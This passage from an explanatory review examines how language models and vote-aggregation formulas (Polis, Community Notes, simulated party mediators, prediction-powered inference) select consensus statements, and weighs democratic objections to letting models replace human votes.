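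For each project, a party's agents first wrote down their lawmakers' positions. A different model, acting as mediator, used these to write four candidate statements meant to bridge the party's internal differences. Every agent wrote a one-sentence verdict on each candidate. The system compared the meaning of that sentence with five reference sentences, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and converted it into a rating from 1 to 5. The candidate with the highest mean rating won, and the mediator used the agents' comments on it to write four new candidates. This continued for five rounds.

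The dissertation measures success by *coverage*. It groups a party's lawmakers into factions by their past votes and counts a faction as covered if its agents rate a statement at least 3.75 on average. It then compares the mediator's statements with the party's official press release on the same project. The table shows how often the mediator's coverage was reliably higher after five rounds. The middle column repeats the test using a model's ratings, which are based on lawmakers' speeches about the project itself. The last column gives the correlation between the two kinds of rating for the press releases.

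| Party | Projects with higher coverage | Same test, using speeches | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |

The mediator did better in 47 of the 62 comparisons in the first column, but it had a considerable advantage. It had read the positions of the agents that would grade its statements and, from the second round, their comments. The press releases had a different purpose, since parties use them to persuade voters and often to look united.

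The study uses each lawmaker's recorded vote on a project to set the agent's starting position, not to test the results. This keeps the agent from arguing for the wrong side, but the vote doesn't show whether the lawmaker would accept a particular compromise, and no lawmaker rated the statements. The speeches are the nearest thing to an outside check, and the results are mixed. For the Centre, the mediator's statements beat the press release on 9 of 10 projects, but the agents' ratings correlated at only 0.25 with ratings based on speeches. For the FDP, successes fell from 9 of 10 to 3 of 7 when the ratings were based on speeches, though the two counts cover different sets of projects because fewer had usable speeches.

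Gudiño-Rosero also averages coverage over all four candidates before selecting a winner, so the results describe the mediator's drafts and not the benefit of choosing among them. The selection rule can also result in a winner with lower coverage than another candidate. Suppose a party has factions of 5, 4, 2 and 2 lawmakers. One candidate gets mean ratings of 4.2 and 4.1 from the two larger factions and 3.0 from the smaller ones, and another gets 3.76 from everyone. The first wins because its overall mean is higher, at 3.80, even though it covers only two factions and the second covers all four.

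In another version, the dissertation had every agent write a candidate, as on Habermolt, instead of using a mediator. Coverage was lower for all three parties in that test. First giving each faction its own mediator helped the Greens and the Centre but not the other parties. In Habermolt's comparison, the agents' own drafts did better than drafts from one central model, so the two simulations support opposite conclusions about who should write the candidates.

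### Groups of models that agree too often

For some tasks, researchers can compare simulated groups with the human groups they represent. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used recorded discussions of the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, and most people get it wrong at first.

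Shao replayed 100 of these discussions with one agent per participant. Each agent started from the answer its participant gave before the discussion, and on each turn it could post a message or pass. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in two modes, an ordinary chat mode and one that reasons before answering. A group reached consensus if all its members ended with the same answer, right or wrong.

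Consensus among the human groups was hard to measure because about a fifth of participants never posted. The records kept their last known answer, which could be out of date. The human rate was 24% with those answers included and 57% among people who had posted at least once. The next table shows how the gap between agents and people, in percentage points, depends on the counting method.

| Groups compared | Human consensus | Gap, chat mode | Gap, reasoning mode |
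|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, last recorded answers | 24% | 62 | 72 |
| 98, submitted answers only | 52% | 34 | 44 |
| 45 in which everyone posted | 51% | 34 | 44 |

The two fairer comparisons give similar estimates, but Shao chose them after seeing the results. The estimates are also imprecise. For the 45 groups, the 95% interval for the gap between simulated groups and people is 19 to 49 points in chat mode and 30 to 59 in reasoning mode. Even at the lower ends of these intervals, the simulated groups reached consensus much more often than people did. A different model, Qwen3-14B, also produced too much consensus, reaching it in 66% of all 100 groups.

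Agents that agreed more often didn't necessarily give better answers. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that models couldn't rely on the well-known solution, the reasoning agents still agreed in 99% of groups, but in 74% of groups they agreed on a wrong answer.

In another test, the agents could not see one another's messages. Consensus in chat mode dropped from 87% to 31%, so most of it had depended on reading what the others wrote. In reasoning mode it dropped only from 100% to 91%. Agents running on the same model can therefore reach the same answer without discussion because they solve the problem in the same way. Habermolt is closer to this version of the test because its agents rank statements separately, so a nearly unanimous ballot there could come from the model they share rather than from their users.

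### How far this carries over to value questions

The Wason task has a correct answer, which can lead agents to agree. In reasoning mode, 86% of the agents' changes of mind were towards that answer. Questions about taxes or abortion have no such answer, so there is no reason to expect the same gap of 34 to 44 points.

Shao tried the same method on a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and got the opposite result. The discussion involved 20 students in five groups. Students who had looked for jobs started with different opinions from those who hadn't, but by the end the gap between the two sets' average opinions had fallen from 2.59 to 0.60. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the agents closed the gap by only about a third as much as the students did. In the third, which reminded agents of their original opinion at every turn, they closed it by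 64% as much. Because there were so few students and each version was run only once, Shao treats these figures as purely descriptive.

*DEBATE* (2025), which used a much larger dataset, found the opposite. It compared agents with 2,788 people who discussed matters of opinion in 697 groups of four. Agents that had only received instructions agreed with one another too quickly, and training them on human discussions brought them closer to people's behaviour. This is better evidence than 20 students in one classroom, and it suggests that too much agreement is the more common error on value questions as well. Since agents can also agree too little, designers can't correct simulated support by subtracting a fixed amount.

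Neither result shows how the choice of statement would be affected. Agents that are too agreeable would change the winner only if they overrated some drafts, such as bland ones, more than others.

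## Systems in use: people vote and a formula picks the winner

Some large systems collect real votes instead of simulating them. On Polis, participants vote on one another's comments about a public issue. In Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, volunteers rate short notes that add context to misleading posts. In both systems, a formula then turns the votes into a result, much as the Habermas Machine counted its participants' rankings.

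Both formulas reward approval from people who usually disagree with one another, which designers call *bridging*. If the formulas simply counted supporters, a comment could win on the votes of one large camp.

### Polis: multiplying agreement across groups

Polis users can add comments, but they can't reply to anyone. They have to vote on other people's comments before submitting one (Pentland and Tsai, *Toward building deliberative digital media*, 2024). The software then sorts users who tend to vote alike into opinion groups, a method that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues presented in *Polis* (2021).

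The platform's current documentation, in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, defines a comment's score in two steps. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the comment as

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2).

It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half for a group that hasn't voted yet and prevent division by zero.

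Take 100 people in two groups, one of 80 and one of 20, who all vote on two comments:

| Comment | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 agree | 4 of 20 agree | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| B | 56 of 80 agree | 14 of 20 agree | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

B wins, although fewer people agree with it. The measure's designers intended this, because they wanted one small group united in opposition to be able to keep a comment from scoring well. Each group counts once, whatever its size. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate among the groups instead. Its organisers usually define the groups in advance, for example as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding exercise.

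The result depends on how the software groups people, as The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. If the same 100 people cast the same votes but fell into two groups of 50, with each comment's opponents split evenly between the groups, A would win instead, scoring 0.62 to B's 0.48. Designers who want people to make the choice therefore still influence it when they pick a clustering method.

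Adding 1 and 2 also does little to lower the scores of comments with very few votes. With two groups, a comment that only three people in each group have voted on, and all support, scores 0.64, while one that 390 of 500 people in each group support scores 0.61. An organiser who publishes the top comments should set a minimum number of votes.

In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to choose principles for a language model. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements on how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The team used the votes to score each statement on group-aware consensus, another name for the measure above, and kept those that passed a cutoff the team chose. It then merged overlapping statements and decided their final wording as instructions for training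 the model.

Each statement also received only about 34 votes on average. If half came from each of two groups, each group's agreement rate would be based on 17 votes and have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That error is tolerable for picking dozens of principles, where a few mistakes near the cutoff matter little, but it would be too large for reliably picking one statement out of several close ones.

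### Community Notes: what is left after viewpoint

X says it shows a note publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful". The algorithm doesn't ask anyone for their politics. It infers viewpoints from the ratings, using a *matrix factorisation*, which explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each note. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The predicted rating of note *n* by user *u* is

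μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ,

where μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is how generous the user is. The user's viewpoint is fᵤ, and fₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one side. That leaves iₙ, the note's helpfulness score, which measures the approval that viewpoint and generosity can't explain. X publishes a note if this score is above a threshold, which the Community Notes team put at 0.40 when they described the algorithm in 2022.

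For a simple example, let μ be 0.2 and give 20 raters the same generosity, with iᵤ at zero. Sixteen have a viewpoint of +1 and four a viewpoint of −1. All sixteen on the first side find note P helpful and none of the other four do, so 80% of raters approve of it. The equations are

0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0,

which give fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0.3. Note Q gets a "helpful" rating from twelve of the sixteen and three of the four. Only 75% of raters approve, but the rate is the same on both sides, so fₙ is 0 and iₙ is 0.55. Q passes the threshold and P fails.

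The real fit also pulls every note's score towards zero. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, point out that this pull is equally strong for all notes, while the evidence that counteracts it grows with the number of ratings. If the pull had the weight of three ratings, Q would be 0.34 with five ratings and 0.42 with ten, assuming the same approval and a viewpoint term of zero. A good note with few ratings therefore stays hidden. This is stricter than Polis, where six votes were enough to win.

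X also has a filter for notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, such a note stays in the "needs more ratings" category even if dozens of people have rated it and most liked it.

If no Community Note on a post reaches the threshold, X shows none. A deliberation system could likewise tell a group that no draft has enough support, instead of publishing the least unpopular one.

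### AI writers and human raters

In mid-2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that models and people should both write notes but only people should rate them, and that the ratings should help to train the models. X admitted the first AI writer that September, and it labels AI-written notes as such. The programme has thus automated much of the writing but left the final selection to people.

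R Street compared 31,464 AI notes with about 392,000 human ones from September 2025 to March 2026. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months from November 2025 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown publicly, all posts (R Street) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected, all posts (R Street) | 2.3% | 4.1% |
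| Undecided, all posts (R Street) | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Median hours from submission to verdict (R Street) | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Shown publicly, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median number of ratings, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 22 | 51 |

According to R Street's figures, raters approved AI notes twice as often as human notes, but the two sets of notes had different purposes. AI writers can only submit notes on posts they classify as misleading, while 17.6% of the human notes said a post wasn't misleading. X also lets AI writers submit more notes as their success rate rises, so the more successful writers come to supply most of the AI notes.

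Li and Bakker's comparison avoids those problems and gives the opposite result, but it has a different bias. X gave their system a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came before the AI ones, and the human notes collected more ratings. To correct for this, they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. With so few ratings left, only 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have been shown, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

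The same person often rated both kinds of note on a post. In 71% of these comparisons the two ratings were equal, and in the rest people preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time, a small but real advantage. The advantage also varied with politics. In one version of the analysis, AI notes led by about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but by only 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Under a bridging formula, the more sceptical side's approval is the hardest to win.

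Human raters also caught unnecessary notes that the models' own checks had missed. Li and Bakker's system decided whether each post needed a note and then checked the text's quality. But people who found fault with its notes called them unnecessary 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the note corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. R Street found the same pattern across all AI writers. A quality check that assesses only writing and sourcing would pass many of these notes.

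Human voting is slow. AI notes waited about as long for a verdict as human ones, and one verdict in ten took nearly two days or more. Writing notes faster can still make the whole process finish sooner. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an AI writer run by the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI. On posts where it and another writer both proposed a note in June 2026, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. The paper also reports that X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived.

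### Undecided notes

Most notes never get a verdict, and a shortage of votes is only part of the reason. R Street classed 7,040 of the undecided AI notes as needing more ratings and the rest, about 15,500 or more than two thirds, as blocked by the polarisation filter. Miller and colleagues put more weight on missing votes. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes from all writers had fewer than the ten ratings that X effectively requires to show a note.

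R Street estimates that about 6,200 of the 7,040 notes would have been shown if enough people had rated them, because 88.8% of AI notes with a verdict got a favourable one. That rate leaves out every note that the filter blocked for lack of support across viewpoints. If those count as failures, the rate drops to 26% and the estimate to about 1,800 notes. The lower estimate may also be too high or too low, since notes that attract few raters are probably on less prominent posts. More votes would help some of these notes, but not those that people with different viewpoints disagree about.

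### Models before and after the vote

Miller and colleagues write that users, rather than the platform or an AI, control which notes X shows. No note by the Community Writer appears without human approval, but models decide which of its drafts people get to rate. For each post, two language models write up to three drafts each, and a classifier picks the best draft from each model. Other models then reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. In the largest of the four feeds it reads, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts over 28 days and submitted notes on 8,981 of them, so models ruled out 88% of the posts before anyone voted. Raters approved a note on 946 of the remaining posts, or about one in ten.

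Another model can end the vote early. It checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note once it has three ratings if the note looks almost certain to fail. Once a note has five ratings, the model can delete it with less certainty. This saves raters a lot of effort. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but used only 22% of the ratings. SpaceXAI reported these figures about its own writer, although X publishes the ratings and SpaceXAI has released the writer's code.

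Early deletion also makes mistakes hard to detect, because a deleted note can't collect the votes that would have kept it up. The team can test the model on other writers' notes, which usually stay up, but these may attract different ratings. A more reliable test would be to leave up a small random share of the notes marked for deletion and see how many succeed.

X is also trying Collaborative Notes, a system closer to the Habermas Machine's critique round, in which people influence the wording as well as the choice of note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that a model drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. The model then revises the note, and the cycle repeats until the note has a stable "helpful" status or two weeks have passed.

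Supernotes, a system by De, Bakker and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to combine the existing notes on a post into many new drafts. A scoring model trained on millions of past ratings then picks the draft that a varied group of users seems most likely to find helpful. In an experiment on 100 posts, recruited participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. They also rated Supernotes more helpful than ordinary summaries written by a language model.

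That result supports using past votes to choose among new drafts, but it doesn't show how much the scoring step contributed, because a Supernote differs from an ordinary summary in both how the model wrote it and how the system selected it. The comparison with existing notes also gave the Supernote an advantage, since it could draw on everything people had already found and written. Raters on X, where timing and attention matter, may respond differently from paid participants who read both texts side by side.

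### What a human vote costs

The biggest drawback is the amount of attention required from raters. R Street counted 304 ratings for every AI note that X showed and 908 for every human one. If each rating took a minute and a half, volunteers spent about 43,100 hours rating AI notes over seven months, including about 6,900 hours rating notes as unnecessary. Small deliberating groups have fewer drafts to read, but also fewer people to share the reading.

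Volunteers also choose what to give their attention to. Columbia Journalism Review looked at almost two million notes and found that X had never displayed the vast majority. On Polis, a comment submitted late in a discussion may have far fewer votes than an early one. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* points out that participants can sometimes see results while they are still voting. Later votes may therefore be partly influenced by earlier ones.

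People who vote may also differ from those who don't. Pentland and Tsai argue that members of marginalised communities have little reason to spend time, attention and mobile data on discussions they barely influence. A bridging formula can't correct for this because it balances only the viewpoints of people who take part. Community Notes has a similar problem with the people who write notes. Indicator, a publication that covers the programme, found that contributors writing in Japanese were over-represented among the most active.

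To increase participation, Pentland and Tsai suggest giving voters lottery tickets, with more tickets for those who pick a policy that turns out to be popular. Tickets for voting could well bring more people in, but the extra tickets would give people a reason to back the likely winner over the policy they want. Pentland and Tsai describe the result as a prediction market, so a group using it to check a model's forecast would be comparing one forecast with another.

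Organised voters can exploit the bridging formula. Columbia Journalism Review also found users of the messaging app Telegram working together to push notes. In the Polis example, seven extra accounts would be enough to reverse the result. They would vote like the smaller group on other comments so that the software placed them in it, then agree with A and disagree with B, raising A's score to 0.39 and lowering B's to 0.36. The formula protects small groups by giving their members' votes more weight, so fake votes in those groups also count for more. On X, an attacker would first have to build a rating history that resembled the other side's.

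A few AI accounts already write a large share of the notes, and some of the voting may be automated too. After X opened the programme to AI, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight such accounts wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator. X allows only people to rate notes, but a volunteer can ask a chatbot what to think of a note or have software cast the vote. There is no good estimate of how common this is. Some human writers do rely on chatbots, since 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's data cited X's own chatbot, Grok.

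Automated ratings would bring back the errors that a human vote is supposed to catch. If 60% of people approve of a note but 90% of automated raters do, and one rater in five is automated, measured approval will be 66%. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions won't correct this. If the automated raters run on the model that wrote the note, they may also repeat its mistakes, such as taking jokes literally.

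### Correcting predictions with a sample of votes

A group doesn't have to choose between a model that reads everything and people who can't. It can have the model predict everyone's approval of each draft, ask a random sample of people to vote, and use their votes to correct the predictions. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. The corrected approval of a draft is

average prediction for everyone + average of (vote − prediction) in the sample.

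The second term estimates the model's average error. It removes shared error without anyone having to know the cause.

Suppose a model predicts 72% approval for draft A and 68% for draft B in a large population. For each draft, 80 randomly chosen people vote yes or no:

| Draft | Predicted approval | Average error in the sample | Corrected approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.68 | +0.01 | 0.69 |

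B is now ahead by 0.05, but this lead may be due to chance. If the gaps between individual votes and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4, each corrected value has a standard error of 0.4/√80, or about 0.045, and the difference between two separate samples has a standard error of about 0.06. The 95% interval for B's lead then runs from −0.07 to 0.17. The correction removes the lead the model predicted for A but doesn't establish a winner.

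The group could publish both drafts or collect more votes. If B's true lead is 0.05, the group would need about 1,000 votes on each draft for an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking the same people about both drafts would usually require fewer votes, because if the model overestimates someone's approval of one draft, it may well overestimate their approval of the other.

The predictions still add precision after the correction. With votes alone, the standard deviation would be about 0.47, since roughly two thirds of people approve of each draft. The 80 votes are therefore as precise with the model as about 110 would be without it. This gain is modest, and it grows only if the model predicts individuals well. If the predictions are poor enough, they add noise, and the group would do better to ignore them. A refinement of the method gives the predictions less weight when they match the sampled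 votes badly.

Testing 16 drafts this way, with 80 votes on each, would take 1,280 votes, so a designer would probably collect votes only on the few drafts the model ranks highest. The correction can't move up a good draft that the model ranked near the bottom unless people also vote on some low-ranked drafts.

The highest corrected value still overstates the winner's support, as the highest prediction does. If all 16 drafts had the same true approval, the overstatement would average about 8 percentage points. To report how much support the winner has, it is better to ask a second sample of people.

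The same correction works with a bridging formula if the designer applies it to each opinion group separately. In the Polis example, a random sample of 80 people from the whole population would include only about 16 members of the smaller group, and that group's corrected rate would have a standard error of 0.10. Sampling 40 people from each group would reduce the error to 0.06. Because the formula gives the smaller group so much influence, extra votes from that group are more useful than extra votes from the larger one.

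The method assumes that the sample is random and that the people in it answer. An open invitation to vote, like the one X relies on, doesn't meet those conditions. The corrected figure would then describe approval among people who choose to vote, and the standard error, even if small, would not account for how they differ from the wider population.

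## Arguments from democratic theory: prediction in place of a vote

Correcting predictions with a sample of votes makes them more accurate, but they are still estimates of how people would vote. One argument against letting a model choose applies even if those estimates are perfect. The argument is that members of a group authorise an outcome by voting, giving it its standing as the group's decision, whereas a prediction only estimates what they would have authorised.

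In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) recall a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a supercomputer briefly interviews one citizen, the "voter of the year", and then decides who will run the country. Even if the computer always picked the person citizens would have elected, they could not refuse its choice or vote a government out.

This objection also applies to a small group. Suppose a model correctly predicts that three of five participants prefer draft A and two oppose it. If the model decides, the two lose to a forecast of a choice that nobody made, rather than to three people who chose draft A and could have changed their minds until the last moment. More accurate predictions would not resolve this objection, so it is separate from the ones about bias and error.

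The strength of the objection to replacing a vote with a prediction depends on how the statement is used. A council that wants to know what residents think before making its own decision may need only an estimate, much as it might use an opinion poll. A union that publishes a statement in its members' name needs more than an estimate. Revel and Pénigaud similarly would use such systems as a compass to help people find common ground, but not to make binding decisions.

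### Replacing the vote and replacing the argument

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, list authorisation among six values that democratic procedures serve. In their account, citizens should control political power through a procedure that gives each of them a right to an equal say, and this control is part of what authorises people to act on their behalf. They don't explicitly contrast votes with predictions. Their case against AI representatives rests more on the other things a group gives up when models stand in for its members.

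To test the idea fairly, they assume that the representatives work well. They grant that a model might follow a citizen's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But people who delegate their politics to a model don't take part themselves, so they lose the chance to change their minds by dealing directly with opponents. The losing side also has less reason to accept the result, because a language model's choice is opaque and often impossible to reproduce, while anyone can see how a majority vote produced its winner.

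That last point is a stronger objection to a model judge than to a simulated election. The rule that counts the predicted ballots can be public, and anyone with access to a fixed reward model could rerun the election. A participant could then confirm that the Schulze count was correct, but she still wouldn't learn why the model predicted that she preferred C to B.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine gives people a secondary role. The article contrasts the machine's predictions with the exchange of arguments that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after, puts at the centre of democratic politics. Participants take part four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate statements, and always alone. Palomo Hernández calls them "political patients" rather than political agents. Because they never argue with one another, the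 machine's legitimacy can rest only on the agreement it produces.

This objection would stand even if participants voted on every draft, because they would still be ranking statements in private instead of arguing about them. It applies to Polis too, and it supports adding a discussion more than it supports any particular selector. The article also says that the design rules out ending without an agreement. The count always returns a winner, but an organiser could withhold a winner that had little support, as X does with Community Notes.

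Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedure that expresses it, because the setting shapes people's preferences. A model trained on rankings from before a discussion may predict those rankings perfectly and still fail to predict how the group would vote afterwards. Somebody has to decide whether the model should predict people's preferences before the discussion or after it.

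### How the replies fare in three kinds of system

A model can pick the final text, shortlist drafts for a vote, or only set the order in which people see the drafts, with all of them staying on the ballot. A reply to democratic objections can work well for one of these arrangements and fail for another.

**People review the result.** Tessler and colleagues describe the mediator's statements as meant for the participants' approval. If the model picks the final text, a yes-or-no vote can authorise choosing that text over no statement, but not over drafts that nobody saw. Lazar and Manuali make a similar point about the well-rated abortion slate, since participants might have endorsed another slate more. If the model makes a shortlist, the vote authorises the choice among the shortlisted drafts. If the model only orders the drafts, the vote covers all of them.

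**A model can search through more drafts than people can read.** Few people would read 64 drafts on a single question. Low and colleagues point out that AI mediators save the mediator's time, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion evolves. Slow participation also has drawbacks. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, experts and advocates reformed the allocation of donor kidneys in the United States through rounds of public feedback. The new rules were widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

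Finding a better text through a wider search doesn't give that text more authority, but it may still justify letting a model pick the final text when little is at stake. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that authorisation matters far more for the coercive power of the state than for a chatbot's conversational norms. The argument from wider search is stronger when the model only shortlists four of sixty-four drafts, because a generator that wrote only four would also leave out the other sixty. But the model's four may all reflect the same bias, while four random drafts don't favour any particular kind of statement. A model that only orders the drafts keeps part of the benefit without removing any of them.

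Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democratic politics is short of proposals, and they suspect that some generated statements win approval by being vague. The doubt about a shortage is reasonable for contested policies but weaker for wording a joint statement, where the 2022 experiment measured a gain from choosing among drafts.

Staff and chairs already set agendas. Lazar and Manuali describe a project on the Remesh platform in which facilitators chose an initial slate of policies and experts refined it, before the public voted on each policy and on the slate as a whole. This is a fair precedent for letting a model draw up a shortlist, but a poor one for letting it pick the final text, because the public still made the final decision. Having a model order the candidate statements is like arranging the items on an agenda, which most groups leave to a chair.

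People accept a chair's power partly because they can ask for reasons, propose an amendment or elect someone else. They usually can't do any of these with a model's shortlist. Lazar and Manuali, discussing summaries, write that human errors tend to cancel out across many people, while one model can repeat its bias in every case. But software can record every draft it rejects, which few committees do.

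**People can correct the predictions.** If all participants check and correct their predicted ballots, as Tessler and colleagues suggest they could, those ballots are votes, and even a system in which the model picks the final text would meet the objection. But checking a ranking of 16 drafts means reading all 16, which is the work the model was supposed to save. If people make no corrections, they may agree with the predictions or may not have paid attention to them, and few of Habermolt's users ever revised their agents' opinions. If the model makes a shortlist, people have to correct its predictions before it removes any drafts. These corrections matter most to the people whose preferences the model predicts worst. If the model only sets the order of the drafts, a wrong prediction draws some attention away from a draft but leaves it on the ballot.

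Predictions also hide refusals to vote. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) used more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate how abstainers would have voted in 363 scenarios from participatory budgeting and national elections. The aim was to recover the results of fuller participation, though the paper acknowledges that abstaining can be legitimate and send a message. If 30 of a group's 100 members boycott a vote because they reject the question, and a model fills in their ballots, the result no longer shows their protest.

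*One Person, One Bot* (2025) takes a more favourable view of AI surrogates and compares using one to hiring a lawyer. The comparison works for an agent that a person has chosen, can instruct and can dismiss, but not for a reward model that the organiser chose for everyone. A group could still agree in advance to accept a model's choice, as the parties to a dispute accept an arbitrator's, and that would authorise the procedure, at least for those who agreed. If a majority imposed the procedure on the rest, the minority would be in the position Lazar and Manuali describe, with a result they can't inspect and little reason to accept it.

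### The power to leave a draft out

Shortlisting gives the model more influence than it appears to, even though people make the final choice, because a draft that the model removes before the vote can't win. Participants who never see that draft don't know that they could have chosen it.

The nine voters in the earlier example of a cycle show how much this can matter. Whoever removes one draft before the vote decides the result:

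| Draft removed | Remaining vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y beats Z, 7 to 2 | Y |
| Y | Z beats X, 5 to 4 | Z |
| Z | X beats Y, 6 to 3 | X |

Each of these votes is honest, and each winner has a real majority. The voters would have no reason to suspect that a different shortlist would have led to a different result.

Cycles may be rare, but a shortlist can change the winner even when there is no cycle. In the five-person example, A beats both other drafts by three votes to two. Suppose a model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and shortlists the two drafts with the highest minimum rating, to protect the least satisfied member. It keeps B and C, and C then wins the vote by four to one. One can defend C as the fairer choice, but the designer, not the group, ruled out A by picking the shortlisting rule.

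The order of the drafts can have nearly the same effect as a shortlist when people don't read to the end. If only 5 of 100 voters reach the last draft, a rule that requires ten ratings will exclude it. The organiser can prevent this by giving each person a different random order, or by asking some people to start further down the list.

### Making rejections open to challenge

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws a common lesson from Palomo Hernández and other critics of the Habermas Machine: participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents their contributions, because their endorsement alone isn't enough. For a shortlist, that means giving them some way to challenge the removal of a draft.

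The simplest safeguard is to publish the rejected drafts before the vote, with their predicted scores and the rule used to reject them. Few people will read 60 extra statements, but a single member who finds a better one can tell the others. Grouping near-copies would shorten the list. Publishing the drafts after the vote would still help researchers and critics, but it would help the group only if members could reopen the decision.

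An organiser can also test the model's shortlisting by reserving a place on the ballot for a rejected draft drawn at random. This does little for any particular draft: if the model fills three of four places from a pool of 64, each of the other 61 drafts has only a 1 in 61 chance of getting the last one. If the shortlisting were no better than chance, the random draft would win about 25 votes in 100. If it won only 10, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the group would have good evidence that the model was removing mostly weaker drafts. Because this test only measures what wins votes, the organiser should also check whether some minority keeps ranking the random draft above the model's picks.

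A right to propose one's own text is the strongest safeguard, because it doesn't depend on what the generator wrote. Polis and Community Notes already give participants this right, but the Habermas Machine doesn't. In a group of five, anyone could add a draft to the ballot, but a group of 1,000 would need a limit. If a proposal requires signatures from 5% of members and each member can sign only one, the ballot grows by at most 20 drafts. This safeguard favours people with the time and confidence to write, so it works best alongside the others.

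### Consensus on rules for AI

None of these safeguards lets participants change the question or decide what happens to the answer. Palomo Hernández complains that in the Habermas Machine's experiments, a model wrote the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist views. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that members of a democratic association should control its agenda. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could use the same machine on its own questions.

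Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, found similar limits in a programme that OpenAI launched in 2023. The programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. Moats and Ganguly read the teams' reports, contacted all ten teams and heard from representatives of six. They identified six assumptions that most of the projects shared: participation should work at a large scale, concern one general model, take one standard form, produce abstract principles, reach consensus and involve a representative sample.

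They object to consensus partly because the principles that everyone accepts may be too general to use. Republicans and Democrats might agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but that gives a chatbot little guidance on how to answer a question. They also argue that small, marginal groups remain marginal in a representative sample, where larger blocs can outvote them. One of the ten teams, Recursive Public, shared the worry about consensus and instead used language models to map the variety of opinions as a starting point for in-person negotiations.

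Moats and Ganguly also tried a different approach in a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata. The researchers expected to hear concerns about culturally inappropriate examples. But after using ChatGPT to write a quiz, one teacher worried that it would give teachers across the country similar questions, which students could then predict. That problem might never have come up in a vote on principles written beforehand. One informal session can't show that open discussion generally works better, but it shows that a fixed set of drafts can miss concerns like this one.

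For their other criticism, they cite Marci Harris of Pop Vox, who argued at a civic technology conference that a process isn't democratic unless it is binding, and that without something at stake such exercises are "market research". This is compatible with Revel and Pénigaud's view that AI-generated statements shouldn't bind anyone, as long as the model's output stays advisory and a later vote of the participants is binding. OpenAI described its programme as a pilot with no binding results, so even a vote on every draft would not have obliged the company to adopt the winner.
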